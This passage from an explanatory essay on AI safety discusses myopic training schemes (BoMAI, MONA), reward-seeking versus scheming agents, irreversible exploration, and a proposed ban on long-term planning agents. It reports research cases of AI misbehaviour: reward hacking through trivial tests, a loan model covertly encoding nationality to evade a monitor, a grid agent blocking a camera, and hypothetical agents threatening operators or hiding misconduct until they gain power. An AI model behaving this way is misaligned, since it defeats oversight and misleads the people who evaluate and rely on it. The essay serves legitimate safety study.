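where η is a constant and the information concerns both the world and the mentor's way of acting. As the agent learns, it has less left to discover, so it calls on the mentor less often. The paper proves that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided that its hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true policy.

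Confinement does not make the answers correct. BoMAI has a reason to convince the operator even when it is wrong, so operators might have to use later episodes to look for faults in earlier proposals. It might also threaten to cause damage outside unless it receives a high reward. According to the paper, such a threat would be weak because the operator could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving the room. The larger drawback is that the room rules out most of what people want from agents, such as running a business or maintaining software. BoMAI is also as impractical to compute as AIXI.

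### Approval in place of foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a myopic method on real language models. Shah is the paper's senior author. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Instead of crediting an action with all the later reward in its episode, MONA credits it only with

r^I + r^A,

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to. A soup robot trained this way would open cabinets because somebody approved of looking for pots, and not because training had found that opening them led to soup.

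This is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later one that collects undeserved reward. Training no longer rewards the early action for what it makes possible, unless the overseer approves of that action.

In the first experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward when the program passed those tests. A separate score checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs were better. The researchers had told the model at the start that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they think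 this subtly affected what it learned.

In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. In the made-up data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model avoided the monitor's penalty but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

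The third experiment varied the horizon directly. In a small grid world, an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step that doesn't. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first. The second box increases the total reward unless it takes about 100 extra steps. With a horizon of one step and good approval, the agent pushed in one box as intended. With a long enough horizon, it blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but they still found horizons at which it did so without blocking the camera.

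This experiment is some of the clearest evidence that lengthening the horizon alone can produce tampering. But its main version calculated the best behaviour from a table of states, so it shows what a longer horizon rewards but doesn't show how readily a large network would learn that behaviour.

The protection also depends on how people produce the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing it on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision. The model being trained then learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the cheating returned. Approval from a prediction market could fail similarly, because traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high score without objecting to how the model got it.

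MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that lists the expected answers. It also removes some benefits of reinforcement learning. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move in advance, so a MONA agent would have struggled to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for future systems whose cheating people can no longer detect. They do not recommend it for current systems, for which they prefer better monitoring.

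It is less clear what a MONA agent would come to want. Its training gives it no reason to prepare for future cheating, but rewards actions that look good for the long term. Carlsmith warns that a similar scheme, daily ratings for long-term profit, may instil goals that extend beyond the episode. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pursue multi-step cheating for reasons that did not come from their training. A network trained with MONA could learn any goal that earns approval, unlike BoMAI, whose designers specify what it maximises.

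### Which agents tests and incentives could control

Reward-seekers that care only about the current episode's score should be the easiest to catch. Researchers can leave a soup robot's scoring panel unlocked and watch what it does. Such a robot has no reason to pass up points now to look trustworthy later. It will leave the panel alone only if it expects tampering to lose it more points than it gains, perhaps because it suspects a test that will affect its score before the episode ends.

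Such an agent is also relatively easy to steer. Carlsmith imagines asking an AI for a legal and ethical plan to make a billion dollars within a year. The AI cares only about the reward for its next suggestion and isn't powerful enough to seize control of that reward. If its user can recognise good suggestions, even without being able to invent them, the AI's best strategy is to make good ones. It can therefore help with a long-term project without having a long-term goal.

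That arrangement works only as well as the user's judgement. If the AI can make bad advice look good, the user will get bad advice, which could do great harm in medicine or engineering even if the AI does not seek power. Anyone who offers a prompt reward can also sway a short-sighted agent. An agent that supervises another AI might report that AI's misconduct for a reward, but ignore it if offered a larger reward.

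A far-sighted reward-seeker has more reason to leave the unlocked panel alone, because it could lose years of reward if its users stopped trusting it. According to 80,000 Hours, Shah accepts that an AI might avoid doing anything suspicious until it had the power to succeed, and that safety methods have to withstand this strategy. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence that the agent is safe. People could still influence such an agent by offering it reward, but only if they could credibly promise to keep providing it. In the earlier calculation, the agent considered taking control because people might one day stop its reward, and a larger reward today would not remove that possibility.

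Now suppose the robot wants as many bowls of soup as possible to exist over the next thousand years. This robot is a schemer, and it may pass the same tests as a far-sighted reward-seeker. But it cares about points only while they protect its goal or its influence. If it became secure enough to ignore its developers, offering it more points would not change its behaviour.

Some long-term goals are harmless. Developers already want models to refuse to help with a bomb that would go off in ten years, which requires some concern for what happens after the conversation. Shah also notes that well-intentioned and badly intentioned models may seek some of the same means, because these are useful for almost any goal. An agent with other long-term goals could therefore be the safest of the three or the most dangerous, and developers might not be able to tell which from its behaviour in training.

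Shortening the horizon thus replaces a rare and possibly irreversible danger with more frequent cheating that people are more likely to notice. This is worthwhile if they act on what they notice. But if developers penalise only the cheating they detect, they may train the model to hide it, as the loan experiment showed.

### Exploration that cannot be undone

Even an agent that doesn't want power can do permanent damage while it learns. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that unlimited exploration eventually destroys or incapacitates the agent, and their theorem applies equally to other things the agent could destroy. If each experiment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an irreversible accident, the chance of at least one accident in 1,000 experiments is about 63%.

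A short horizon removes one motive for exploring, but it also gives the agent less reason to avoid harm that comes after the episode ends. Suppose a robot making soup could open an unlabelled valve to find out whether it makes the stove hotter. If this caused a gas leak that harmed people only after the episode ended, a robot that cared only about this episode's reward would ignore that harm. BoMAI avoids some of this danger because a person chooses its exploratory actions, and its learning guarantees do not require mistakes to be reversible. MONA relies on the overseer to foresee the leak.

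The theorem does not describe most current systems, because language models do not explore every possible course of action forever, and developers usually train them in copies of environments that they can reset. The danger grows if agents continue to learn in the real world, where resetting is impossible and many copies of an agent may run experiments at once, such as testing whether reward comes from the box or the camera.

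### A proposal to restrict long-term planning agents

A University of Oxford summary of the 2022 paper quotes Cohen asking whether policymakers could write laws to ensure that nobody deploys such agents. In April 2024, Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed in *Science* that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The category includes long-horizon reinforcement-learning agents and other systems designed to choose plans by how well they serve a goal over a long period.

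The case for a ban rather than a testing requirement was that tests of a sufficiently capable agent are unlikely to reveal its dangerous tendencies. An agent that recognises a test may behave well until it is over, and one that doesn't might do real harm during it. This reasoning applies best to far-sighted agents and gives little reason to ban short-sighted ones, which should show their tendencies more readily when researchers give them a chance to cheat.

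Regulators would have to decide how long a horizon is too long, and then find out what horizon a system has. The second task would be difficult because a developer could report week-long episodes even though training rewarded the model for preparing for later episodes, or the model had learned a goal with no time limit.

No government appears to have adopted the ban. The European Union's AI Act, which legislators had largely settled before the article appeared, places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, which regulators can check much more easily than how far ahead the model plans.
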